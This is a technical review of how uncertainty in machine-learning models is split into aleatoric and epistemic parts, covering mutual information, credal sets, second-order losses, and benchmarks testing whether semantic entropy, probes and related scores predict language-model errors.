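In the Bayesian version, the members are draws from a *posterior*, a belief based on the training data about which model is right. This belief is a *second-order distribution*, meaning a probability distribution over possible output distributions. Real ensembles approximate it only coarsely because they usually have just five to ten networks. With M members, mutual information also cannot exceed log₂ M bits. If five models have a total entropy of 10 bits over thousands of possible answers, the formula must label at least 7.7 of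 those bits aleatoric, however little the models have learned. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies how the attainable combinations of values depend on the number of members and classes.

### Conflict and ignorance

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2023) lists properties that uncertainty measures should have and tests the entropy formula against them. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner has no information. For a yes/no question, the paper represents this state as a uniform belief, in which every probability θ of "yes" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

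The average θ is then 0.5, so total entropy is 1 bit. The average entropy over all values of θ is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information. Suppose a second learner believes that θ is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, with equal chances. Total entropy is again 1 bit, but the entropy at each of those values is zero, so mutual information is 1 bit. The second learner knows more than the first because it has ruled out every intermediate probability, yet its epistemic score is more than three times as high.

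The arithmetic is right, as Wimmer and colleagues say. They object that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, but people read it as ignorance. I think a defender could accept this and keep the formula, because it correctly measures something narrower, namely how much learning θ would help predict the next answer. Under the all-or-nothing belief, learning θ would determine the next answer. Under the uniform belief, it might not help, because θ could turn out to be 0.5, which would leave the next answer as unpredictable as before.

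No measure can satisfy both the property about ignorance and the strict form of another property on the list, which says that spreading a belief out without moving its average should raise epistemic uncertainty. If, for each θ, a share θ of the uniform belief's weight there moves to 1 and the rest moves to 0, the average stays the same and the result is the all-or-nothing belief. The second property therefore requires the all-or-nothing belief to score higher than the uniform one, which the property about ignorance forbids.

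Mutual information satisfies the property about spreading. Because entropy is concave, mutual information cannot fall when beliefs spread out around a fixed average. Wimmer and colleagues claim that it does not satisfy the property, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the claim, but the supporting example compares beliefs with different averages, 0.7 and 0.5.

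A stronger objection is that mutual information depends on where the members' probabilities lie, not only on how far apart they are. If two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, mutual information is 0.03 bits. If they give 0.8 and 1.0, it is 0.11 bits, although the gap is the same. Wimmer and colleagues think that such a shift should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. (The effect in their own example is much smaller than they report. Mutual information is 0.039 bits when beliefs are spread evenly over 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.043 bits when they are spread evenly over 0.45 to 0.85, but they print 0.04 and 0.08.) Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on the loss function. Under log loss, a forecaster who says 1.0 when the true probability is 0.8 risks an infinite penalty, so disagreement near certainty does lead to larger losses.

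### Replacing the measure

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, keep the split and change the measure. They treat each label as its own yes/no question and use variance in place of entropy. If θ is a label's probability and θ̄ its average over the ensemble, then:

θ̄(1 − θ̄) = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ

The left side is total uncertainty. On the right, the first term is aleatoric uncertainty and the last is epistemic. Members at 0.4 and 0.6 now get the same epistemic score, 0.01 per label, as members at 0.8 and 1.0. The total summed over all labels is Gini impurity, so Brier loss produces this split.

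Using variance does not fix the problem with ignorance. The uniform belief has a variance of 1/12 and the all-or-nothing belief 1/4, so the better-informed learner still scores higher. Sale and colleagues claim only that *total* uncertainty is highest under the uniform belief. In practice, the change makes little difference to detecting unfamiliar images. Networks trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits had an AUROC of 0.882 with variance and 0.895 with mutual information. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, the values were 0.761 and 0.760.

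The per-label figures may be more useful than their sum. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on body scans of patients with and without tumours. For one patient with several tumours, the ensemble had negligible epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could ask doctors to annotate more examples of only those two diseases. However, this is one illustrative scan, and Sale and colleagues do not test whether the extra annotations would have helped.

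A more radical proposal is to replace the second-order distribution with a *credal set*, which lists the plausible distributions without weighting them. This avoids an ambiguity in uniform distributions over θ, which can mean either that every θ is known to be equally likely or that nothing is known about θ, two states that call for different conclusions. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, describe two ways to split the uncertainty of a credal set. In both, the total is the highest entropy in the set. In the first, the lowest entropy is the aleatoric part and the difference is the epistemic part. In the second, the epistemic part is computed first, with the *generalized Hartley measure*, and the remainder is the aleatoric part.

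For a yes/no question, the Hartley measure is the width of the interval of plausible probabilities. If "yes" has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, then 0.1 certainly belongs to "yes", 0.1 certainly belongs to "no", and the other 0.8 could belong to either. The measure multiplies that 0.8 by log₂ 2, which equals 1, because there are two possible outcomes.

| Plausible probabilities of "yes" | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy | Epistemic part, as the difference | Epistemic part, by Hartley |
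|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Complete ignorance, in the bottom row, now gets the highest possible epistemic score. But the two methods disagree considerably about the other rows, and it looks hard to choose between them by argument alone. Credal sets also usually include every mixture of their members. An ensemble whose members predict 0 and 1 then produces the whole interval from 0 to 1, so a learner that has ruled out all intermediate values can't be distinguished from one with no information.

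### Does the total have two parts?

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should sum to total uncertainty. A learner that has seen no flips of a coin that is in fact fair should have maximum total and epistemic uncertainty. If both maximums are 1 bit and the two parts must sum to the total, the aleatoric part has to be zero, but the coin's true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit. Ideal measures on a common scale therefore cannot sum to the total at the start of learning.

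This refutes a common interpretation of average member entropy, but not the entropy equation itself, which is an identity that holds for every ensemble. Average member entropy is the randomness that the members' predictions assign to the data, and that amount may be wrong when the ensemble has little information. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. Under the uniform belief it is 0.72 bits both for a fair coin, whose true entropy is 1 bit, and for a coin with heads on both sides, whose true entropy is 0 bits.

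Experiments by Wimmer and colleagues show the effect. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two standard datasets, using ensembles of ten networks and, separately, a method that samples variations of a single network. More training examples do not make the images clearer, so the researchers expected the aleatoric estimate to approach its true value from below. In three of four cases it instead started high and fell. They also shrank images of handwritten digits to 3 × 3 pixels. The ensemble's accuracy fell sharply and its aleatoric estimate rose, but its epistemic estimate stayed close to zero.

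The two numbers may also carry much the same information. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large 2024 benchmark in which aleatoric and epistemic scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, though it adds that later work qualifies the result. If two scores rank images in nearly the same order, a developer learns little from the second about which images need more data.

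### Uncertainty that more training data cannot reduce

Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data can remove. In an influential 2017 paper, Kendall and Gal described it as uncertainty that enough data can explain away. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) still calls it reducible in principle and says that additional data reduce the disagreement between models. Young's preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a small example in which this definition contradicts the mutual-information measure.

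Suppose an input can be 0 or 1, and a hidden bit J is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At input 0, every label is a fair coin flip independent of J. At input 1, the label always equals J. All the training data come from input 0, but the model has to predict the label at input 1. This is like a drug trial that enrols only adults when the unknown fact matters only for children.

The proof has four steps.

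1. The training labels have the same distribution whether J is 0 or 1. A dataset of any size therefore carries no information about J.
2. The label to be predicted equals J. Its entropy given the training data is 1 bit, no matter how many examples there are.
3. Anyone who knew J could predict the label perfectly, so the conditional entropy is zero. The formula assigns nothing to the aleatoric part, and mutual information is the full 1 bit.
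4. A single label observed at input 1 reveals J and brings mutual information to zero.

All of this uncertainty counts as epistemic under the measure, but none of it does under the definition, because no amount of further training data reduces it. It would then have to be aleatoric, but step 3 gives the aleatoric part a value of zero, so the measure is inconsistent with the definition.

The obvious response is that epistemic uncertainty only has to be reducible *in principle*, by some data, such as a label at input 1. Young replies that this gives up the original definition and makes reducibility depend on which data one is allowed to collect. If any data are allowed, the definition merely restates the measure. He also argues that engineers act on the narrower definition, whatever they say they believe. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more of the same data.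 Researchers validate new estimators by showing that the score falls as the dataset grows, and at least one popular method builds this decline into its formula.

I find the reply convincing as a criticism of those practices, but less convincing as a new point about the concept. Young himself credits earlier authors with observing that the source of an uncertainty is distinct from its reducibility. He adds a proof that the two standard commitments conflict and a calculation of how much the conflict matters.

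That calculation shows that the example does not depend on having no training data at all at input 1. Suppose labels there match J only 90% of the time. Mutual information starts at 0.53 bits, and one observation at input 1 cuts it to 0.21. If one training example in a million comes from input 1, more data will eventually reduce the mutual information, but Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the original amount remains, on average, after 780,000 examples.

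More data can even raise the epistemic score. Young gives an example with two independent random bits, J and the answer Y, and a sensor that reports only whether they differ. Before the reading, knowing J would not help predict Y, so their mutual information is zero and the whole bit of uncertainty about Y counts as aleatoric. After the reading, Y is still just as unpredictable, but knowing J would now reveal it, so mutual information rises to one bit and all the uncertainty counts as epistemic.

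Young proposes three categories instead of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. A single epistemic figure merges the last two, so readers can't tell from it which kind of data to collect. Checking calibration does not separate the two kinds of epistemic uncertainty either. A model that outputs 0.5 at input 1 is perfectly calibrated across many such problems, since J is 1 in half of them.

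### When the members agree

The argument so far takes the second-order belief as given. In practice, people estimate it from the spread of an ensemble, and Young shows that this spread can depend on how the members were trained.

In the version of his example with 90% reliable labels, an ensemble that faithfully sampled the posterior would be the divided one from earlier, with some members predicting 0.9 and others 0.1. But if the members are networks trained on many simulated problems, with J redrawn each time and predictions graded against the answer at input 1, the best single prediction is 0.5, because the training data never reveal J. As training succeeds, every member approaches 0.5, and the ensemble becomes the unanimous one. Its mutual information goes to zero, while the true value stays at 0.53 bits.

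Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks. Their mutual information fell from 0.33 bits early in training, due to their random starting weights, to about 0.0005 bits after three thousand times as much training. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* discusses a related worry about large networks and cites Kirsch's (2025) proposed explanation that a large network may already average over many smaller predictors internally, which would make separately trained copies agree.

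The opposite failure occurs when many solutions fit the data equally well. Young analyses linear models with more weights than training examples, trained by gradient descent from random starting weights. Training does not change the part of the weights that the examples leave unconstrained, so ensemble members keep their initial differences there. For an input x, the variance of their predictions is α² · ‖Px‖², where α is the scale of the starting weights and Px is the part of x that the training inputs do not cover. If the true weights come from a bell-shaped distribution with scale τ, the correct variance is τ² · ‖Px‖². Doubling α therefore quadruples the reported uncertainty even though the evidence is the same. In simulations with 256 members, the measured variance differed from α² · ‖Px‖² by a median of 1.9%.

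Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty is too strong for the linear case. The two variances differ only by the factor (α/τ)², which is the same for every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs in the right order. A developer could use it to choose the 100 most uncertain cases for expert review, but could be badly wrong if they referred every case above a fixed threshold. The collapse in the simulated problems is more serious because a score that is zero for every input cannot be used to rank them.

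### Training a model to state its own ignorance

Ensembles take a lot of compute, so some researchers train one network to output a second-order distribution directly. For a coin, the network would output how plausible each probability of heads is. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) found that the losses proposed for this purpose do not reward a network for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

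A common choice is to average an ordinary loss over the reported belief. Suppose a network's belief gives equal weight to two probabilities of heads, 0.9 and 0.1. If the network reports this belief and the coin lands heads, the Brier loss is 0.02 for the first probability and 1.62 for the second, an average of 0.82. If it instead reports certainty that the probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.5. Both losses are the same if the coin lands tails. Reporting the belief honestly therefore always adds 0.32 to the loss, which is exactly the belief's variance-based epistemic uncertainty, summed over heads and tails.

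The loss is lowest when the network assigns no uncertainty to its estimate, whatever the sample size. After two heads in three flips, the loss-minimizing output is a 2/3 probability of heads with no uncertainty about that figure, and it is the same after 200 heads in 300 flips. Developers often add a penalty for too little uncertainty, but the network's reported uncertainty then depends on how heavily they weight the penalty. One particular combination of loss and penalty reproduces the Bayesian posterior, although that posterior depends on the prior the developer chose.

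Could a cleverer loss solve the problem? Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, conclude that there seems to be no loss that does for second-order beliefs what proper scoring rules do for ordinary probabilities. Part of the reason is visible in the expected loss. If a network holds belief Q and reports R, it expects to lose:

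Σ_y p̄(y) · L(R, y)

where p̄ is the average output distribution under Q. Nothing else about Q appears in the sum. The divided and unanimous ensembles have the same average, so every possible report has the same expected loss under both. A loss cannot make the truth the uniquely best report in each case.

The argument assumes that the loss compares a report with one outcome at a time. Two independent labels for the same input would carry more information, because they agree 82% of the time under the divided belief and 50% under the unanimous belief. A loss computed on pairs could therefore reward a model for distinguishing the two beliefs, but most datasets have one label per input. The results of Bengs and colleagues are a problem for one way of obtaining second-order beliefs, even if everyone agreed on how to define and measure epistemic uncertainty.

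### Starting from the decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are each used for too many different things. "Aleatoric" can refer to noise in the process that generates the data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, or average member entropy. "Epistemic" can refer to uncertainty about a model's parameters, the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove, or mutual information. The different meanings of each term coincide only in special cases.

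The paper's alternative begins with a decision and its loss, and measures uncertainty as the lowest expected loss, as DeGroot did. It then asks how much that figure would fall with more data:

reducible part = current uncertainty − expected uncertainty after unlimited further data

Calculating this requires specifying the loss, the model's learning method, and a policy for collecting data. In Young's noiseless example, a policy that samples only input 0 gives a reducible part of zero and an irreducible part of 1 bit. A policy that includes input 1 reverses the two figures. Mutual information is 1 bit under either policy, because it does not depend on where the next data will come from.

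The account keeps the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty but makes it relative to a plan. The two parts still add up to the total, since the irreducible part is whatever is left over. But the account no longer assumes that the leftover part equals the noise in the world. A model with a mistaken form might remain uncertain, or become wrongly certain, after any amount of data. For the same reason, the paper warns against treating a model's uncertainty as evidence of its accuracy without checking its predictions against an outside source.

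Mutual information is then an estimate of the reducible part, and often a poor one. In simulations with very simple models, the estimate was far off when there were few observations, because it relied on the model's own predictions of future data, which were poor. Yet choosing examples by mutual information worked better in active learning than choosing by total entropy, even where total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction. The paper's explanation is that active learning adds a few labels at a time, and mutual information more closely tracks what the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters. The paper doesn't claim that this holds in every setting.

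Unlimited data are unavailable in practice, so the paper recommends estimating the reduction from a realistic next batch of data. The split also depends on what the developer intends to deploy. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) treats disagreement as a separate term if the developer will choose one member of the ensemble, but as part of the entropy if the developer will use the whole ensemble as a single predictor.

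For a language model, the next useful data may be the user's answer to a clarifying question. Suppose someone asks how tall "the tower" is, two towers are equally likely to be meant, and every model in an ensemble gives each tower's height half the time. The mutual information between the answer and the choice of model is zero, so the uncertainty is aleatoric under the usual formula. But the mutual information between the answer and the tower the user meant is 1 bit, and asking the user which one they meant would remove that uncertainty.

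In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) define epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty the available experiments can reduce, where experiments include clarifying questions and searches for outside information. They criticize the method of Hou and colleagues (2024), who calculate how much clarification lowers a model's entropy, label that amount aleatoric, and then propose to reduce it by asking the user. The calculation is the right one for deciding whether to ask, but aleatoric uncertainty is by definition irreducible, so a developer who took the label literally would conclude that asking is pointless.

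## Tests of whether uncertainty scores predict wrong answers

A developer can check directly whether a high uncertainty score predicts a wrong answer from a model, whatever people call the uncertainty. The usual test has four steps.

1. A model answers several hundred questions for which the researchers have reference answers.
2. A program computes an uncertainty score for each question.
3. A person, a string-matching rule or a second model compares each answer with the reference and marks it right or wrong.
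4. The researchers measure how well the score separates the wrong answers from the right ones.

They usually report an AUROC or a *rejection curve*, which shows how accuracy on the remaining answers changes as the system withholds the most uncertain ones. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. Withholding 40 at random leaves accuracy at about 60%, while a perfect score would raise it to 100% by picking out exactly the 40 wrong ones. A score that catches 30 wrong answers, along with 10 right ones, leaves 50 right answers out of 60, or 83%. The *prediction-rejection ratio* summarises the whole curve:

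ratio = (area under the score's curve − area under the random curve) / (area under the perfect curve − area under the random curve)

The ratio is 1 for a perfect uncertainty score, 0 for random withholding and negative for a score worse than random. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) stops the curve once the system has withheld 75% of its answers, because accuracy on the few that remain is unstable.

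### Semantic entropy on ordinary questions

Discussions of these tests usually start with a 2024 *Nature* study by Farquhar and colleagues, who tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. The sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, search-engine queries and arithmetic word problems. For each question, the researchers computed semantic entropy from ten sampled answers and graded a separate answer that the model generated with little randomness.

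Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy over exact wordings averaged 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning added about 0.1. The average was 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

The method still works on questions of this kind. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested six newer models on trivia questions from TriviaQA and found values between 0.73 and 0.91. Pishehvar and colleagues used a frequency-only version with a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found 0.871, compared with 0.647 for the average token log-probability on the same answers. A recent test by Zhu and colleagues was less favourable, with an average of 0.582, which shows how much the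 results depend on the models, data and settings.

Semantic entropy is no longer clearly the best score. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained small networks to predict Qwen3-14B's errors on TriviaQA from one score at a time, in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. Semantic entropy gave a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.641, while a simpler score, one minus the highest probability of any sampled sequence, gave 0.738. CoCoA, which multiplies the model's uncertainty about its main answer by that answer's average dissimilarity to the other samples, gave 0.753, just below the best single score at 0.754. Goloburda and colleagues likewise found that combinations of token probability and agreement did best on questions with one right answer.

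### Confident errors

Mudgal's tests with Gemma3-1B showed that semantic entropy cannot flag a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Ten replies that name Sydney as the capital of Australia have an entropy of zero, just like ten replies that correctly name Canberra. Drawing more samples would not help, because the ten replies already reflect the model's behaviour accurately.

The damage to AUROC depends on how many errors are of this kind. Let c be the share of wrong answers with zero entropy and z the share of right answers with zero entropy. A wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right one, and ties count half, so:

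AUROC ≤ (1 − c) + c · z/2

If 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers have zero entropy, the highest possible AUROC is 0.88. If 80% of wrong answers also have zero entropy, the maximum falls to 0.52, even if entropy perfectly separates right from wrong among the remaining answers.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared scores based on a model's output with *probes* on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations from answers labelled right or wrong.

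| Model | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Model's judgement of its answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The AUROCs in the last column come from a task that is easier than, and somewhat different from, predicting whether a model's own answers are wrong. TruthfulQA supplies right and wrong answers to each question, and the probe reads the model's activations as it processes one of them. Semantic entropy is calculated from the model's own replies, so it has one value per question. If each question came with one right and one wrong answer, both would get the same semantic entropy, and its AUROC would be exactly 0.5 however well it flagged the model's own mistakes. The table is therefore stronger evidence that activations contain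 information about truth than that a probe would catch 94% of a model's wrong answers in use.

The advantage of probes also depends on the questions. On three more conventional datasets, asking Qwen2-7B to judge its answer gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, and a probe of its activations gave 0.91 to 0.97. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on those datasets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. A developer who expects misconceptions on a new subject would therefore need labelled examples from more than one subject, and still could not assume that the probe would work on the new one.

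Cho and colleagues also tested whether the direction the probe found affects what a model writes. They pushed the activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct along that direction while the model answered 617 new questions. Its error rate was 61% when they pushed hard towards "wrong" and 52% when they pushed hard towards "right". Random directions changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The model's internal state thus contains some usable information about correctness that ten identical answers don't reveal, although steering with it removed only a small part of the errors.

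### Why a single right answer helps

Entropy can also be high when a model's answers are all correct. If someone asks for one component of the fire triangle, "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" are all correct, so a well-informed model may vary its answer. Tomov and colleagues explain mathematically why entropy predicts wrong answers when a question has one right answer, and why that explanation fails when there are several.

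They define *epistemic uncertainty* as the gap between the true distribution of answers, p*, and the model's distribution, p:

gap = Σₐ p*(a) · log₂ [p*(a)/p(a)]

This definition compares the model with the truth, unlike the mutual-information definition, which compares members of an ensemble with each other. If only one answer is right, p* gives it probability 1 and the gap becomes −log₂ p(right answer).

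Their first theorem shows that high entropy guarantees a large gap. In Mudgal's four-option example, the entropy was 1.92 bits. With that much entropy, no option can have a probability above 0.4, so the gap is at least −log₂ 0.4 = 1.32 bits whichever option is right.

Low entropy gives no such guarantee, because the model may be confidently wrong. The second theorem uses the model's average loss to limit how often this can happen. Suppose an entropy of at most 0.08 bits means that the top answer has a probability of about 0.99.

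1. If the top answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.01. In natural logarithms, the loss on that question is at least −ln 0.01 = 4.6.
2. If the average loss over all questions is 0.5, at most 0.5/4.6, or 11%, of all questions can have losses that large.
3. If the model is this confident on 80% of questions, at most 0.11/0.8, or 14%, of its confident answers can be wrong.

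If the average loss is 2, as it could be on questions chosen to elicit misconceptions, the limit rises to 54%. Low entropy is therefore reassuring only if the question has a single right answer and the model does well on that kind of question.

When a question can have several right answers, even high entropy does not guarantee a gap between the model's answer distribution and the true one. For any answer distribution p, the gap is zero if the true distribution is also p. If the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely, the gap is at least log₂ K for K possible answers, because the model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K. The model's output is the same in both cases, so no score computed from it alone can distinguish them. Ensembles have the same problem. If each member is certain of a different answer, mutual information is at its maximum, but the average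 prediction may still match the true distribution exactly.

### MAQA* and AmbigQA*

The argument shows that a correlation is no longer guaranteed, but one may still exist in practice. To test this, Tomov and colleagues added true answer distributions, which ordinary question sets lack, to two existing sets of questions with multiple answers. The resulting sets are MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553 questions).

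Each answer's probability was estimated from how often English Wikipedia states the corresponding fact. A program searched for passages containing a candidate answer and keywords from the question, and an entailment model checked whether each passage supported the answer. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which give probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. Repeating the procedure with another large collection of web text gave similar distributions on average.

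The researchers then measured how often a score ranks the question with the larger gap higher when comparing two questions. Guessing would give 0.5. The ranges below cover six models, except for mutual information, which comes from ensembles of three.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Highest sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
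| Mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the results with ambiguity as close to random. That is fair for most scores on MAQA*, but a value of 0.67 on AmbigQA* is weak but better than random. For the most ambiguous questions, several scores ranked the gaps in the wrong order more than half the time. When the true answers are spread evenly, a model with a flat distribution is closer to the truth than a confident model.

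These figures do not measure wrong answers, however. Suppose a model asked to name one component of the fire triangle answers "fuel" 98% of the time and "heat" or "oxygen" 1% each. Every answer is right, but the gap from the Wikipedia distribution is 2.7 bits, the same as for a model that gives the only right answer to another question a probability of 0.16. Someone who wants one component doesn't need answers in proportion to Wikipedia's coverage. The test matters more for someone who wants the probabilities themselves, as a doctor might when comparing diagnoses. Even then, how often a fact appears in an encyclopedia may differ from how common the disease is. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach the Wikipedia distribution with unlimited data.

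### Separating the sources of uncertainty

Goloburda and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores predict correct answers. They built 539 groups of three questions on the same subject, with one question in each group for each source of uncertainty.

- A precise question has one right answer, so uncertainty should reflect what the model knows. For example: which club was the first to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup?
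- An open question accepts any of several answers. A request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War is of this kind.
- An ambiguous question lacks a necessary detail. The football question becomes one about the first club to win "all three of those tournaments", without naming them.

The scores tracked correctness best on precise questions. On open questions, mean token entropy and similar scores could do better than measures of agreement between samples, because samples that differ might all be right. Token probabilities can also overstate uncertainty when a question has several right answers. If a model spreads its probability evenly over N correct answers, each has probability 1/N and an apparent uncertainty of log N.

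Goloburda and colleagues counted a request for clarification as the correct response to an ambiguous question. The three models they tested almost always chose an interpretation and answered confidently instead, so almost every ambiguous question counted as an error. Asking a model to state its confidence predicted these errors well, especially for the largest model. But a score could do well on this part of the test largely by recognising ambiguity, whether or not it could tell good answers from bad ones.

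Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a separate classifier to estimate the probability that a question is ambiguous. One version of their system used this probability to weight two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones. Another multiplied it by a constant and added the result to a score for withholding the answer. When their error predictor used only semantic entropy, it estimated a 73.8% chance that an answer about the number of levels in Pac-Man was wrong, although both 256 and 21 are defensible answers. With the ambiguity estimate, that chance fell to 0.0%.

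| Prediction-rejection ratio for Qwen3-14B | No ambiguity signal | Best with estimated ambiguity | Best with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.761 | 0.673 |
| Six scores together, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| Six scores together, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.813 | 0.788 |

The improvement in these tests may not come mainly from information about ambiguity. Semantic entropy improved more with the classifier's estimates than with the true labels, even though the classifier was far from reliable, with AUROCs of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability is more informative than a yes/no label. Another possible explanation is that the classifier's estimates also contain information about errors, because it uses other features of the model's output. This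 fits the results for one weak score on TriviaQA, where the estimates raised the ratio from 0.204 to 0.569, while with the true labels it fell slightly to 0.197. It also fits the much smaller gains when the system already has all six scores.

### Raw entropy and an exact posterior

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) tested entropy against a known standard, using 520 constructed scenarios in which a statistical model gives the exact probabilities of three possible states, given the evidence. Two small OpenAI models read the evidence and assigned probabilities to verbal responses that stood for the states.

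The entropy of the raw response probabilities had almost no correlation with the entropy of the exact probabilities (r ≈ −0.001). Dixon used 240 scenarios to fit a correction from the models' log-odds to the exact ones. This raised the correlation to 0.742, so the corrected entropy accounted for about 55% of the variation in the exact entropy.

A correction can have such a large effect because entropy discards the direction of a bias. Suppose there are two states, and a model triples the true log-odds of the first state and then adds 3. If the states are equally likely, the true log-odds are 0 and the model's are 3, so the model gives the first state a probability of 0.95. Its entropy is 0.28 bits, but the true entropy is 1 bit. If the first state has a true probability of 0.27, the true log-odds are −1 and the model's are 0, so the model's entropy is 1 bit, but the true entropy is 0.84 bits.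 Raw entropy therefore ranks the two cases in the wrong order. Subtracting 3 from the model's log-odds and dividing by 3 recovers the true log-odds exactly, but the entropies alone don't provide enough information to make this correction.

This result concerns uncertainty about a state of the world, not wrong answers. The correction required hundreds of cases with exact probabilities, which most questions that people ask chatbots lack. The result does show that a model's probabilities can contain information even when the correlation for raw entropy is near zero. Their usefulness also depended on the prompt. Rewording the prompt rarely changed the corrected estimates by more than a preset margin, but putting the evidence before the definitions of the states did so in 29% of cases for one model and 19% for the other.

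### The clustering critique

In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that most uncertainty scores for language models are a form of *unsupervised clustering*, which sorts items into groups without being told which groups are correct. On their account, these scores measure consistency rather than truth. Semantic entropy groups answers explicitly. Other methods build a network of similarities between answers and use its structure to estimate how many distinct meanings the answers contain. Asking a model whether its answer is true, they say, tests whether the answer lies in a high-confidence region of the model's internal space.

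The description is accurate for methods that compare samples, but it is a stretch for the model's judgement of its own answer. The main evidence is a plot that shows activations for high-confidence and low-confidence answers in different regions. But the confidence is computed from those activations, so we would expect some separation regardless of what the method was doing.

Chen and colleagues also report that different scores rank different questions as most uncertain. They compared the most uncertain 10% of a set of science questions according to each of three methods. The overlaps imply that semantic entropy and the model's own judgement shared about 15% of the questions they flagged, compared with about 10% expected for two unrelated scores. Semantic entropy and the network method shared about 24%. This is good evidence that the choice of score matters, but it fits less well with the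 paper's claim that the methods are "philosophically identical".

Chen and colleagues argue that a model's consistency does not show that its answers are correct. They don't accept high AUROCs as evidence to the contrary, because easy cases dominate the average and the most harmful errors are those the model makes consistently. They would rather know how many errors a score catches when it flags fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. They also want every method to pass a test on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, before anyone applies it to open-ended writing.

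Pishehvar and colleagues found that semantic entropy, computed without correctness labels, predicted wrong answers on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.871 on 250 problems and 0.863 on another 150. They also sent the questions on which a small model was most uncertain to a larger model. Sending 56% of the questions this way gave an overall accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% when the same number were chosen at random and 48.4% when the larger model answered every question.

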